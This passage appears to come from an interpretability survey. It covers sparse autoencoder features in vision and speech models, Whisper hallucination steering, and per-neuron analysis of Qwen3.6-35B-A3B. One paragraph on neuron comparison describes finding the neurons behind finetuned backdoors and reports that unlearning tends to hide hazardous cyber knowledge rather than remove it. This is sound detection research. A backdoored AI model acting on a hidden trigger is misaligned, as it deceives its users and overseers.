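Autoencoders often split a concept across several features, so the researchers matched each attribute with up to three features. These groups matched the attributes better than single features did for every type of autoencoder tested. Suppose 20 photographs show a striped belly. A feature that fires on 10 of them and on no other photographs has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. If a second feature fires on 8 of the remaining 10 and on 2 photographs without stripes, the two together have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.9.

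Features matched to an attribute may respond only to things that tend to accompany it. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 bird pairs, one attribute changes, and in 2,534 scene pairs, an object disappears. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, for example, the features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. The second measure is the average change in the new attribute's features minus the average change in the old one's, so a perfect score for the birds is 2 and no response scores 0.

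Both measures clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones, for which the second measure was about zero. Three earlier measures did not do this reliably. One of them, the monosemanticity score, measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. It barely changed when the researchers replaced a trained autoencoder with an untrained one.

Linear probes trained on labelled examples of each attribute far outperformed every autoencoder, so the vectors contain much information about these attributes that the autoencoders' features don't isolate. In an autoencoder with 2,048 units, the feature matched to "sports ball" retrieved pictures of tennis, including one with no ball in it. Features matched to orange upper parts also fired on birds with orange undersides.

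For TopK autoencoders on CLIP's bird vectors, the match with annotations improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048 units, but the response to edited pairs peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. The decline was milder for DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but this advice may not apply to autoencoders trained on far more data. The CUB training set contains only about 6,000 photographs, and the reconstruction error of two of the four autoencoder types rose with dictionary size on this dataset, a sign of overfitting. Roughly a tenth of the edited bird pairs may be faulty, judging from a manual recheck.

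### The September 2026 test

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested whether a description of a feature predicts its activations. They used images from CUB, 100 ImageNet categories and Caltech 101, a set of photographs of single objects. The features came from DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer, but not from CLIP.

A captioning model describes each square of a four-by-four grid over each image. A language model then receives the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature, and describes what the images have in common. It uses this description to predict the feature's activations in ten other images, five that activate the feature and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the score for one DINOv2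 autoencoder dropped from 0.35 to −0.01.

| Autoencoder on DINOv2 | Units active per patch | CUB | ImageNet | Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 50% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, also did best with the ordinary vision transformer. With SigLIP, the ReLU autoencoder scored slightly higher on average (0.32 against 0.29). All these autoencoders reconstructed DINOv2's activations well, with an R² of at least 0.91, so good reconstruction again did not guarantee features that can be described.

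The researchers conclude that vision SAE features remain rather opaque. The second column is a reason to limit that conclusion, because an autoencoder with half its units active is not usefully sparse. By comparison, Ferrando's autoencoders had 25 of 8,192 units active per patch, or 0.3%. The low scores for the first two types may therefore be due more to their settings than to the method. The captions also discard visual detail, which lowers every score.

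Sixteen people did the same task for two features, which they mostly identified correctly as branches and water. They scored 0.51 and 0.63 on average, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across 14 images, the people's scores and the model's correlated at 0.62, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.87. Chiaburu's group also found that their score did not correlate with the monosemanticity score, which had failed to detect untrained autoencoders in the study by Klotz and colleagues.

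### Editing what the model detects

When Stevens's group edited the features for a bird's markings in the patch vectors, a classifier predicted a different species. In a task that assigns every part of a picture to a category, suppressing the feature for sand or grass removed that category from the output and left the rest of the scene intact.

Gu's group found that editing a single patch feature moved the activation they were monitoring in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases. When they instead adjusted a group of patch features that influence the class token, the class token's features moved in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

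Kravets and colleagues measured how edits affect a model's descriptions. Their method, VISTA, transfers text features to images. The projector normally learns only to help the language model give the right answer. VISTA also trains it so that the text autoencoder can rebuild the activations at the visual tokens. The text features' existing labels then apply to image patches, so nobody has to label visual features from scratch. With DINOv2 and the small Gemma 2, VISTA roughly tripled how often one of the three most active features had a label that fitted the picture. However, because the training pushes the activations towards the text features, this result does not show that the vision model already had those features.

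The researchers removed an object by subtracting its feature's direction at the patches where the object lies, and replaced it by adding another concept's direction there. They tried this on 100 COCO photographs, using the annotators' boxes to find the patches. Another language model judged whether the description had changed as intended and whether it contained invented details. The table counts clean successes, successes with invented details, and failures.

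| Method | Removal: clean / invented details / failed | Replacement: clean / invented details / failed |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 47 / 49 / 4 | 59 / 28 / 13 |
| The same without the added training goal | 10 / 2 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 97 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 18 / 4 / 78 | 7 / 4 / 89 |
| SAE for CLIP's whole-image vector | 11 / 84 / 5 | 8 / 49 / 43 |
| SAE for CLIP's patches | 5 / 55 / 40 | 34 / 31 / 35 |

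VISTA with DINOv2 removed the object in 96 of 100 cases, but in about half of them the description also gained something that wasn't in the picture. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf sitting there. Subtracting a direction leaves the patches with no coherent content, and the language model fills in something plausible. Replacement gives the model something to describe, which probably explains why clean successes were more common with replacement than with removal.

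CLIP's poor localisation also limited what edits could do. Changing only the patches inside the box often had no effect, while changing every patch altered the rest of the scene. After one such edit, meant to turn a cat on a sofa into a dog, the model described a person in a blue jacket beside a fence.

Training with VISTA's objective made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma slightly worse on most standard tests of visual question answering, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved on most of them.

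The researchers also edited concepts with no fixed appearance, such as danger. After they added a direction for danger at the patches showing a dog, the model changed its answer from yes to no when asked whether the dog was safe to approach. These examples are weaker evidence than the object edits because a yes-or-no answer can flip for many reasons, and because the researchers picked them as illustrations and did not measure how often such edits succeed.

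## Speech features in Whisper and HuBERT

A sound recording has no obvious unit like the patches that a vision transformer cuts from a photograph. Thirty seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second is a row of 480,000 numbers. The widely used speech models Whisper and HuBERT both turn this row into about 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds, and pass them to a transformer. Whisper starts with a fixed calculation that engineers designed, while HuBERT learns its first filters from recordings.

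### From samples to positions

Whisper is a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with transcripts, cut into 30-second segments. A program converts each segment into a mel spectrogram, a grid of time against frequency. It measures the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands over a window of 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and repeats this every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 frames of 80 numbers. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing.

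Each band is a detector much like the Sobel filter, except that its weights form a wave. A tone of 200 cycles per second repeats every 80 samples. If the tone and the weights are matching waves of height 1, the weighted sum over 400 samples is 200. If the recording starts 40 samples later, every sample has the opposite sign and the sum is −200. Both sums have the same square. To handle starting points in between, the band adds the squared sum from a second wave of weights, shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The resulting energy stays the same when a steady sound shifts by a few milliseconds, although nearly every raw sample changes. Whisper also takes the logarithm of each energy, so doubling the height of the sound wave adds 0.6 to every band.

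Two small convolutional layers then combine neighbouring frames, and the second moves two frames at a time, which leaves 1,500 positions. Each position covers five frames, or 65 milliseconds of audio. A transformer encoder processes the positions, and a decoder generates the text.

HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) passes audio samples, rather than a spectrogram, through seven convolutional layers with 512 learned filters each. The first layer moves five samples at a time and each of the others halves the number of positions, so there is one output for every 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds. Each output covers 25 milliseconds, so neighbouring outputs overlap by only 5 milliseconds, compared with 45 in Whisper. According to *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), dropping every second position would leave 15 of every 40 milliseconds uncovered in models with this design.

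HuBERT also learns without transcripts. During training, it predicts the sound categories of hidden stretches of audio. An algorithm creates these categories by sorting short pieces of sound into 100 groups, and later into 500 groups based on the model's own activations.

### What the learned filters detect

HuBERT's convolutional layers follow the design of an earlier model, *wav2vec 2.0* (2020). *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor* (Vieting, Schlüter and Ney, 2023) measured how strongly that model's first filters respond to each frequency. Many respond to one band of frequencies, as the mel filters do, but their bands are wider and more evenly spaced. Some respond to several separate bands. The pattern was nearly the same whether the filters had learned from transcripts or from unlabelled audio.

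Learning the filters did not improve speech recognition in this study. Recognisers trained on 960 hours of audiobooks got 3.3% of words wrong on clear recordings with either the mel spectrogram or the learned layers. On harder recordings, they got 7.2% wrong with the mel spectrogram and 7.5% with the learned layers. HuBERT's learned layers do keep some information that is hard to extract from the spectrogram. *MelHuBERT* (2022) reports a pitch-tracking error of about 0.02 for a simple model that used those layers and 0.09 for one that used mel spectrograms.

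Vieting and colleagues also silenced filters in another learned front end, which has 150 of them. Silencing the 20 least selective had no effect on word errors, but silencing the five most selective clearly increased them. The recogniser thus depends on filters tuned to particular frequencies, although nobody required the network to learn such filters.

### How stable the SAE features are

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on all twelve encoder layers of a small Whisper model and of the base version of HuBERT. Each dictionary has 6,144 units, about 50 of which are active at each position. The training audio was about 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds.

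Because SAE features depend partly on the random seed, the group trained a second set of autoencoders on HuBERT with a different seed. Two features counted as a match if they fired together at more than half of the positions where at least one of them fired. Two features that each fire at 100 positions match if they share 70 of them (70/130 = 0.54) but not if they share 60 (60/140 = 0.43). The table gives the share of the 6,144 units with a match in the other run.

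| Test recordings | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Sound events | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |

According to the paper's abstract, the stable share is over 50%, but this is true only of the late layers on speech and layer 10 on music. The low figures may be partly due to units that never fire on a given type of recording and so cannot match anything. For Whisper, the group compared each finished autoencoder only with an earlier stage of the same training run, which doesn't test the effect of the random seed.

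The two models share very few features. At most 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 units had a match in Whisper, which is 3%.

### Speech sounds and events

The clearest features correspond to phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "pat". Aparin's group used a program that marks when each phoneme occurs in a recording. They labeled a feature with a phoneme if that phoneme was present at more than half of the positions where the feature fired. On 1,000 test recordings, at least one active feature had the right label at 92% of positions in Whisper's last layer and 89% in HuBERT's.

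This test is lenient because many features are active at once. If 20 active features were each randomly labeled with one of 40 phonemes, at least one label would be right 40% of the time. Repeating the test with shuffled labels would show how much of the 92% reflects real phoneme detectors.

A second test used recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. Aparin and colleagues removed HuBERT features in order of how well they distinguished the letter A from the rest, and trained a new classifier after each removal. The classifier could barely recognise A after 1,152 features, or 19% of the dictionary, had been removed, but it still recognised the other vowels well until more than 27% were gone. In the reverse experiment, one or two features were enough to recognise a vowel, though hundreds of others also carry information about it. The group notes that for text models, removing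 a few dozen features can be enough to erase a concept such as gender.

The number of removals needed depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, the classifier could no longer identify the vowel after 160 to 400 removals. The group prefers the version without the penalty because it can use any information that remains. However, that version was numerically unstable because there were more features than training examples. The removals affected only the new classifiers, so neither version shows what HuBERT itself uses.

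The researchers looked for single features that could pick out recordings of a labeled event with an F1 score above 0.5. They found features for laughter, sighing and sneezing in both models, but none that reliably detected animal sounds or breathing. One HuBERT feature detected whispered speech with an F1 of 0.6, which is modest evidence because the search covered thousands of features and tried many thresholds for each.

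In HuBERT's layer 11, one feature responds to the beginning of speech and another to the end. The researchers found them by averaging the spectrograms around the moments when each feature fired. The sound's energy came after the centre of the averaged spectrogram for the first feature and before it for the second.

The paper groups the phoneme and vowel tests under "semantic analysis", but these tests concern how words sound, not what they mean. Its evidence for features that represent meaning is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responded to descriptions in several languages and to photographs.

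### Fewer false speech detections

Whisper sometimes outputs fluent text for a recording that contains only noise. Its training data may have paired such recordings with unrelated transcripts. One step in OpenAI's developer guide *Enhancing Whisper transcriptions* is to trim long silences from the start of a file because they can cause wrong transcripts.

Whisper estimates the probability that each audio segment contains no speech. Aparin's group counted a false detection when this probability was below 0.5 for a recording without speech. The recordings came from FSD50K (sound events), MUSAN (general noise) and WHAM (background noise with no intelligible speech). The group left out FSD50K recordings with speech-related labels. The count measures invented text only indirectly, because it doesn't depend on what Whisper goes on to write.

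To choose the features, the group trained a linear classifier on the SAE activations to predict which non-speech recordings Whisper would mistake for speech. They kept the 100 features with the largest weights, positive or negative. During a run, they subtracted a fixed amount from the activation of each feature that predicted a false detection and added the same amount to each that predicted a correct rejection. The autoencoder then rebuilt Whisper's activations from the changed values. The researchers tried features chosen on each collection, several numbers of features and three sizes of adjustment. The best set was chosen on FSD50K.

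They compared this with ordinary steering, which used the difference between Whisper's average activations on the two groups of recordings. They also measured word error rate on clear audiobook readings. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

| Version of Whisper | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
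| Unchanged | 33% | 27% | 51% | 5.1% |
| Autoencoder inserted, no features changed | 31% | 24% | 36% | 5.2% |
| Difference between averages | 20% | 15% | 32% | 5.3% |
| 100 features changed by 1 | 12% | 9% | 14% | 5.5% |
| 100 features changed by 3 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 98.4% |

Changing the features by 1 reduced the average rate of false detections from 37% to about 12% and raised the word error rate by 0.4 percentage points. The useful range is narrow, since at three times that strength Whisper got almost every word wrong (last row).

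Changing the features accounts for only part of the reduction. Aparin's group replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, whereas Templeton's team added the autoencoder's error back when they clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The replacement alone, with no feature changed, lowered the average rate to 30%, which accounts for about a quarter of the total reduction. Most of that drop came from WHAM, and the researchers do not know why.

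The researchers also chose the strength and the number of features using the same datasets that appear in the table, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. The paper is also unclear about which of the twelve layers they changed, naming the last in one place and the eighth in another.

### The experiment on separate test data

In a June 2026 follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues fixed the main weakness of the design by choosing features and settings on 61,896 recordings and running the final test on 26,963 others. They counted every recording that passed Whisper's own filter for silence and noise. That filter rejects a segment only if Whisper assigns a low probability both to speech being present and to its own transcript, so the starting rates were much higher.

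In the small model, changing 25 features in the last layer reduced the rate from 72.6% to 14.1%. In large-v3, a much bigger version, changing ten features in each of two layers reduced it from 86.9% to 27.3%. The researchers also compared their method on large-v3 with Calm-Whisper, which changes the decoder attention heads that seem responsible for invented text. The table shows results for UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises.

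| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech recordings accepted as speech | Word errors, clear speech | Word errors, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| Difference between averages | 90.2% | 4.1% | 6.7% |
| SAE features in the last layer | 30.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| SAE features in two layers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| Calm-Whisper, heads switched off | 24.1% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
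| Calm-Whisper, heads retrained | 15.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

The SAE features again worked much better than the difference between averages. But the version with the fewest false detections nearly doubled the word errors, and retraining a few attention heads did better on every measure. AxBench had also ranked finetuning above SAE features for language models.

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not clearly help predict which recordings would fool the models. For large-v3, classifiers scored 0.80 with SAE features and 0.77 with the raw activations, where 0.5 is chance. For the small model, the raw activations were slightly better. The SAE was useful for changing the model.

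The damage was far greater in Mandarin. The small model's error rate, measured in characters instead of words, rose from 22% to 79% on one test and from 27% to 93% on another. Inserting the autoencoder without changing any feature had already made Mandarin transcripts worse, probably because its training audio included no Chinese speech.

### Other audio models

The finding that many features share the evidence for one sound extends beyond vowels in HuBERT. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to seven audio models. In CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP for sounds, about eight features on average carried the evidence for a label. The speech models spread it over more features, which were also more polysemantic.

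Corrupting the recordings left a small Whisper model's activation vectors pointing in roughly the same direction, but the features that a classifier relied on stopped firing. The model's score fell more than any other's. Features that look reliable on clean recordings may therefore fail on noisy ones.

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the most direct comparison of text and audio features, because it studies a model that handles both. It tested how well automatic labels predicted when features would fire on new examples. Text features scored 0.92, audio features 0.65 and features that respond to both 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

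One possible reason is that the tools for labelling sounds are worse than those for text. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that current audio models cannot describe features as reliably as language models describe patterns in text. Aparin's group had this problem when they gave short clips to a captioning model and had a language model summarise the captions. The method found features for ringing alarms and birdsong, but it labelled a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

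The other possibility is that audio features really are less distinct. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) studies language models that accept audio and compares small sets of components that reproduce their behaviour. The sets for audio generally recovered less of the behaviour than sets of the same size for text, which suggests that the models spread their processing of sound across more components.

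A speech synthesiser could help separate the two explanations, at least for vowels. Researchers could change a vowel's main frequencies in small steps and record each feature's response, much as Cammarata's team did with drawn curves. They would not need a captioning model to interpret the results.

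## The neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B

Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Whisper and HuBERT, as on language models, because they did not expect individual neurons to make sense. In October 2026 Cammarata argued that researchers can study language models directly, neuron by neuron. The most detailed evidence came a month later from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It is a mixture of experts with about 35 billion parameters, of which it uses only about 3 billion on any one token. In each layer, a small router sends the token to a few of many separate groups of neurons, called experts. One more group, the shared expert, processes every token.

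### A gate, a signal and a fixed vector

The curve detector 3b:379 computes one weighted sum and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A neuron in Qwen, as in most current language models, computes two weighted sums of the residual stream. One is a gate, which determines whether the neuron is on. The other is a signal, which can be positive or negative. The activation is their product, after a smooth threshold on the gate:

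a = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h)

Here h is the residual stream at the token, g and u are the neuron's two lists of weights, and SiLU(z) = z ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream. The vector w is the same for every input, so the input determines only how much of w the neuron adds, and with which sign. The table shows an invented neuron.

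| Gate | Signal | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 | 11.8w |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 | −11.8w |
| −6 | 3 | −0.04 | Almost nothing |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 | 0.8w |

Suppose that w raises the score of "hot" as the next token and lowers the score of "cold". The neuron then promotes "hot" in the first row and "cold" in the second. The texts that produce a positive signal may have nothing in common with those that produce a negative one, so researchers describe each end of the range, or pole, separately, with its own top-activating examples and its own effect. Ranking the examples by absolute activation would mix the two lists and might make the neuron look polysemantic even if each pole had a single meaning.

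### From 1.7% to 90%

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL. The project scored each description by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, which is not a mixture of experts, have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata's group does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The audit is preliminary, though Cammarata reports similar results for mixtures of experts and for models with trillions of parameters.

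Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not comparable. They come from different models, one of which, GPT-2 XL, dates from 2019. One figure counts neurons and the other counts poles. If 10% of poles were unclear, and these were spread randomly across neurons, both poles would be clear in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and many of those would still have two jobs, one for each pole. The 2023 criterion was whether a description could predict activations, while the audit's was whether a pole has one main job. A pole can have one main job even if nobody can predict how strongly the neuron will fire on a given token.

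Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL, the older model, with current AI tools and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so the newer model can account for only a small part of the jump from 1.7% to 90%. Better tools and a more lenient question account for the rest, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

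A neuron looks broader, though not arbitrary, when its weak activations are counted. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weak activations include stories of other voyages and steam engines, and one for Donald Trump whose weak activations include MAGA hats and people close to him. Cammarata removed the overall percentage at one point but restored it because early readers wanted a rough number. In the smaller sets Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures at strong activations.

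Some neurons appeared to mix unrelated functions because of the tools used to study them. One tool listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron because it looked only at the words before the activation. In many of those texts, the next word was "boat". Mowshowitz quotes a similar case from a much larger model, in which a neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings and some Bengali. The base64 strings also contained "pr" words when decoded.

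Such cases show that a neuron can look harder to interpret than it is, but a long label can make a neuron look easier to interpret than it is. Cammarata describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That label is impressive if it predicts the neuron's behaviour on new text. But people will find "one job" for more neurons if they can use a whole sentence than if they can use only two words. Labels should therefore be judged by whether they make correct predictions, which the companion paper tested on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

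### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless as units of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups or directions mattered. The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly might be too varied for a short description to cover. Or descriptions might be too vague to predict when a neuron fires.

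For each token, the experts chosen in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. To test whether single neurons matter, Goodfire's team kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.00 would become 2.06, and the typical probability that the model gives to the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

That is a small increase for such a large cut, but an average can hide large errors on a few tokens. The loss would also rise by 2.9% if it doubled on one typical token in 35 and stayed the same on the rest, and in a long chain of reasoning one bad token can spoil the answer. Tigges's group treated reasoning separately and looked at restoring it with "double-negative" activations, which occur when the gate and the signal are both negative, as in the last row of the table above. These activations are usually small.

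The experiment also left the shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. This fits a shared expert of about 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) ÷ (4,096 + 512) is 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same 2.9%. That is about 550 neurons per layer, so the model is still sparse, though somewhat less so than the headline figure suggests.

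Goodfire's team found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description therefore needs to cover only about 6% of a neuron's activations. Cammarata is wary of percentiles in an essay, and rarely active neurons illustrate the problem. If a neuron fires strongly on one token in 10,000, its top 3% contains 300 tokens per 10,000, of which 299 are weak activations, so a description of that range would mostly describe noise. A cut-off at some fraction of the neuron's highest activation would avoid this, but each neuron would need a different cut-off.

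### Sorting activations by circuit

Two texts can look unrelated and still have the same effect inside the model, so Tigges and colleagues began with a neuron's connections rather than with similarities among the texts that excite it. They traced which earlier neurons drove a given activation and which later neurons used the result. They call this small network of connections a subcircuit, and they grouped similar subcircuits into modes. A neuron has one mode if the same kinds of neurons drive it and use its output whenever it matters.

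Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had either a single mode or one mode that mattered far more than the others. The rest had only a few modes that mattered, and the researchers could describe each one. They also used random directions as baselines, which is a necessary check because a grouping procedure will always produce some groups.

One neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. The two modes may be linked by meaning, since tornadoes are common on Colorado's eastern plains, or by spelling, since "Colorado" and "tornado" end in the same letters. A list of example texts could not show which is the case, but the subcircuits can, because they contain the neurons that feed each mode.

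In two case studies, Tigges's group traced how the model distinguishes the meanings of a single neuron. It does so using other neurons that are active at the same time. If a neuron responds to both Colorado and tornadoes, a later layer can tell the two apart by also using the output of a neuron for weather.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

AI agents wrote the descriptions after running their own experiments on each neuron. The researchers then tested each description in several ways, giving only the description to another language model that acted as judge.

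In the detection test, the judge had to say whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which makes the test fairly easy. Most random passages have nothing to do with the American West, so a description of the Colorado neuron that was too broad, such as "US states", would still score well. Passages about Denver, Utah or the Colorado River would be a harder test.

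Base rates also matter if someone uses the description to search ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. In 100,000 passages, the judge finds 95 of the 100 real cases but also picks out 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its picks are correct.

The simulation test is stricter because it requires a number for every token. Goodfire's team ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with those that the judge predicted from the description. This removed 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation of the strong activations would remove. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation removed 0.08 of that increase, a score of 73% would mean that the simulated activations removed 0.058, a little over half of the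 whole increase. The score depends on the effect on the model, so predicting activations that make no difference does not raise it.

In the last test, agents used the descriptions to write new text meant to excite the neurons. The text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This resembles the optimised images of curves, except that the agents work from verbal descriptions, so success is evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the neurons. The test covers only extreme activations, so a neuron with a rare second mode would pass just as easily.

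### What a neuron adds to the stream

A description of when a neuron fires can miss what it does. Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic give the example of a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that fires on a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", but its published automatic description, based on when it activates, does not mention the name.

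The sign of the signal also matters. The neuron's gate is open only when the signal is negative, so the neuron always adds a negative multiple of its fixed vector w. A researcher who examined what w promotes would see the reverse of the neuron's effect.

To read what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, an Anthropic technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one matrix per layer, and that matrix turns a vector in the residual stream into a list of tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy values from some positions corrupt the average, and that they get better readings by grouping the activations and giving little weight to groups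 that give poor readings. A neuron that looks meaningless through the older lens may therefore have a meaning that the lens missed.

Readings of this kind are the basis for the finding that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. This finding can be reconciled with earlier reports of polysemantic neurons because those reports concerned inputs. The John neuron would count as polysemantic by that standard, since it responds to both hacking tools and the New Testament, but it makes the same contribution in both cases. Counting outputs is less informative for neurons with several modes, such as the one for Colorado and tornadoes, because their meanings occur in different texts.

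Shone and Dunlap also examined two other reasons researchers had given for abandoning neurons. The first was that a model's representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second reason was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. This was true in that making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But those neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact, so a person can read how the model arrives at it.

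### Neurons as steering vectors

Like ordinary steering, a neuron adds a multiple of a vector w to the residual stream, but only where its gate opens. Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore call it a context-gated steering vector in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. If a model already contains hundreds of thousands of these vectors, someone who wants to steer it may not need to train a new one.

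In tests on open models, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their top-activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. The output vectors of these neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. AxBench had ranked SAE features well below prompting and finetuning. Neurons also take less work to obtain than SAE features because they don't require training a dictionary. However, a neuron can strongly affect a model's output without having a clear label. In the *Neuron Persona Library*, which records a model's answers to "Who are you?" with one neuron pushed at a time, 34,220 of 884,736 replies claimed an identity other than an AI.

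The fixed vectors also let researchers compare two versions of a model neuron by neuron. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had gained a hidden behaviour through finetuning, such as a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger is present. Finetuning mostly reused functions that neurons already had, and they could find the neurons behind the new behaviour by comparing each one with its earlier version. They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

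### Neurons per token in 23 models

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai measured sparsity in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, six of them mixtures of experts. It counted the neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in every family that doesn't use mixtures of experts.

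| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Some of the rise in Gemma 3 comes from depth, because the smallest model has 18 layers and the largest has 62. The number per layer still rises about sixfold, from about 780 to about 4,600. The test may also be stricter for large models, because their loss is lower and an allowance of 2.9% is therefore smaller in absolute terms.

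The falling share fits Cammarata's view that larger models learn narrower neurons, since a narrow neuron is inactive on most tokens. The rising number makes it harder to read a model's reasoning from its neurons. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect label, a full account of one predicted token would have 286,000 entries. Explaining a particular behaviour may take far fewer neurons, though. inneratom-ai credits the research organisation Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be small and faithful to what the model does.

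In mixtures of experts, an expert's neurons look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but this may be because the router has already sorted the tokens. If the router sends mostly computer code to one expert, every neuron there will have code among its strongest examples, even a neuron with no preference for code. In two mixtures of experts, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unclear whether this applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because its routing depends much less on which token is being sorted. These results don't test the claim that 90% of poles have one main function, which a labelling study by the same group is meant to test.

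### Labels, combinations and unusual text

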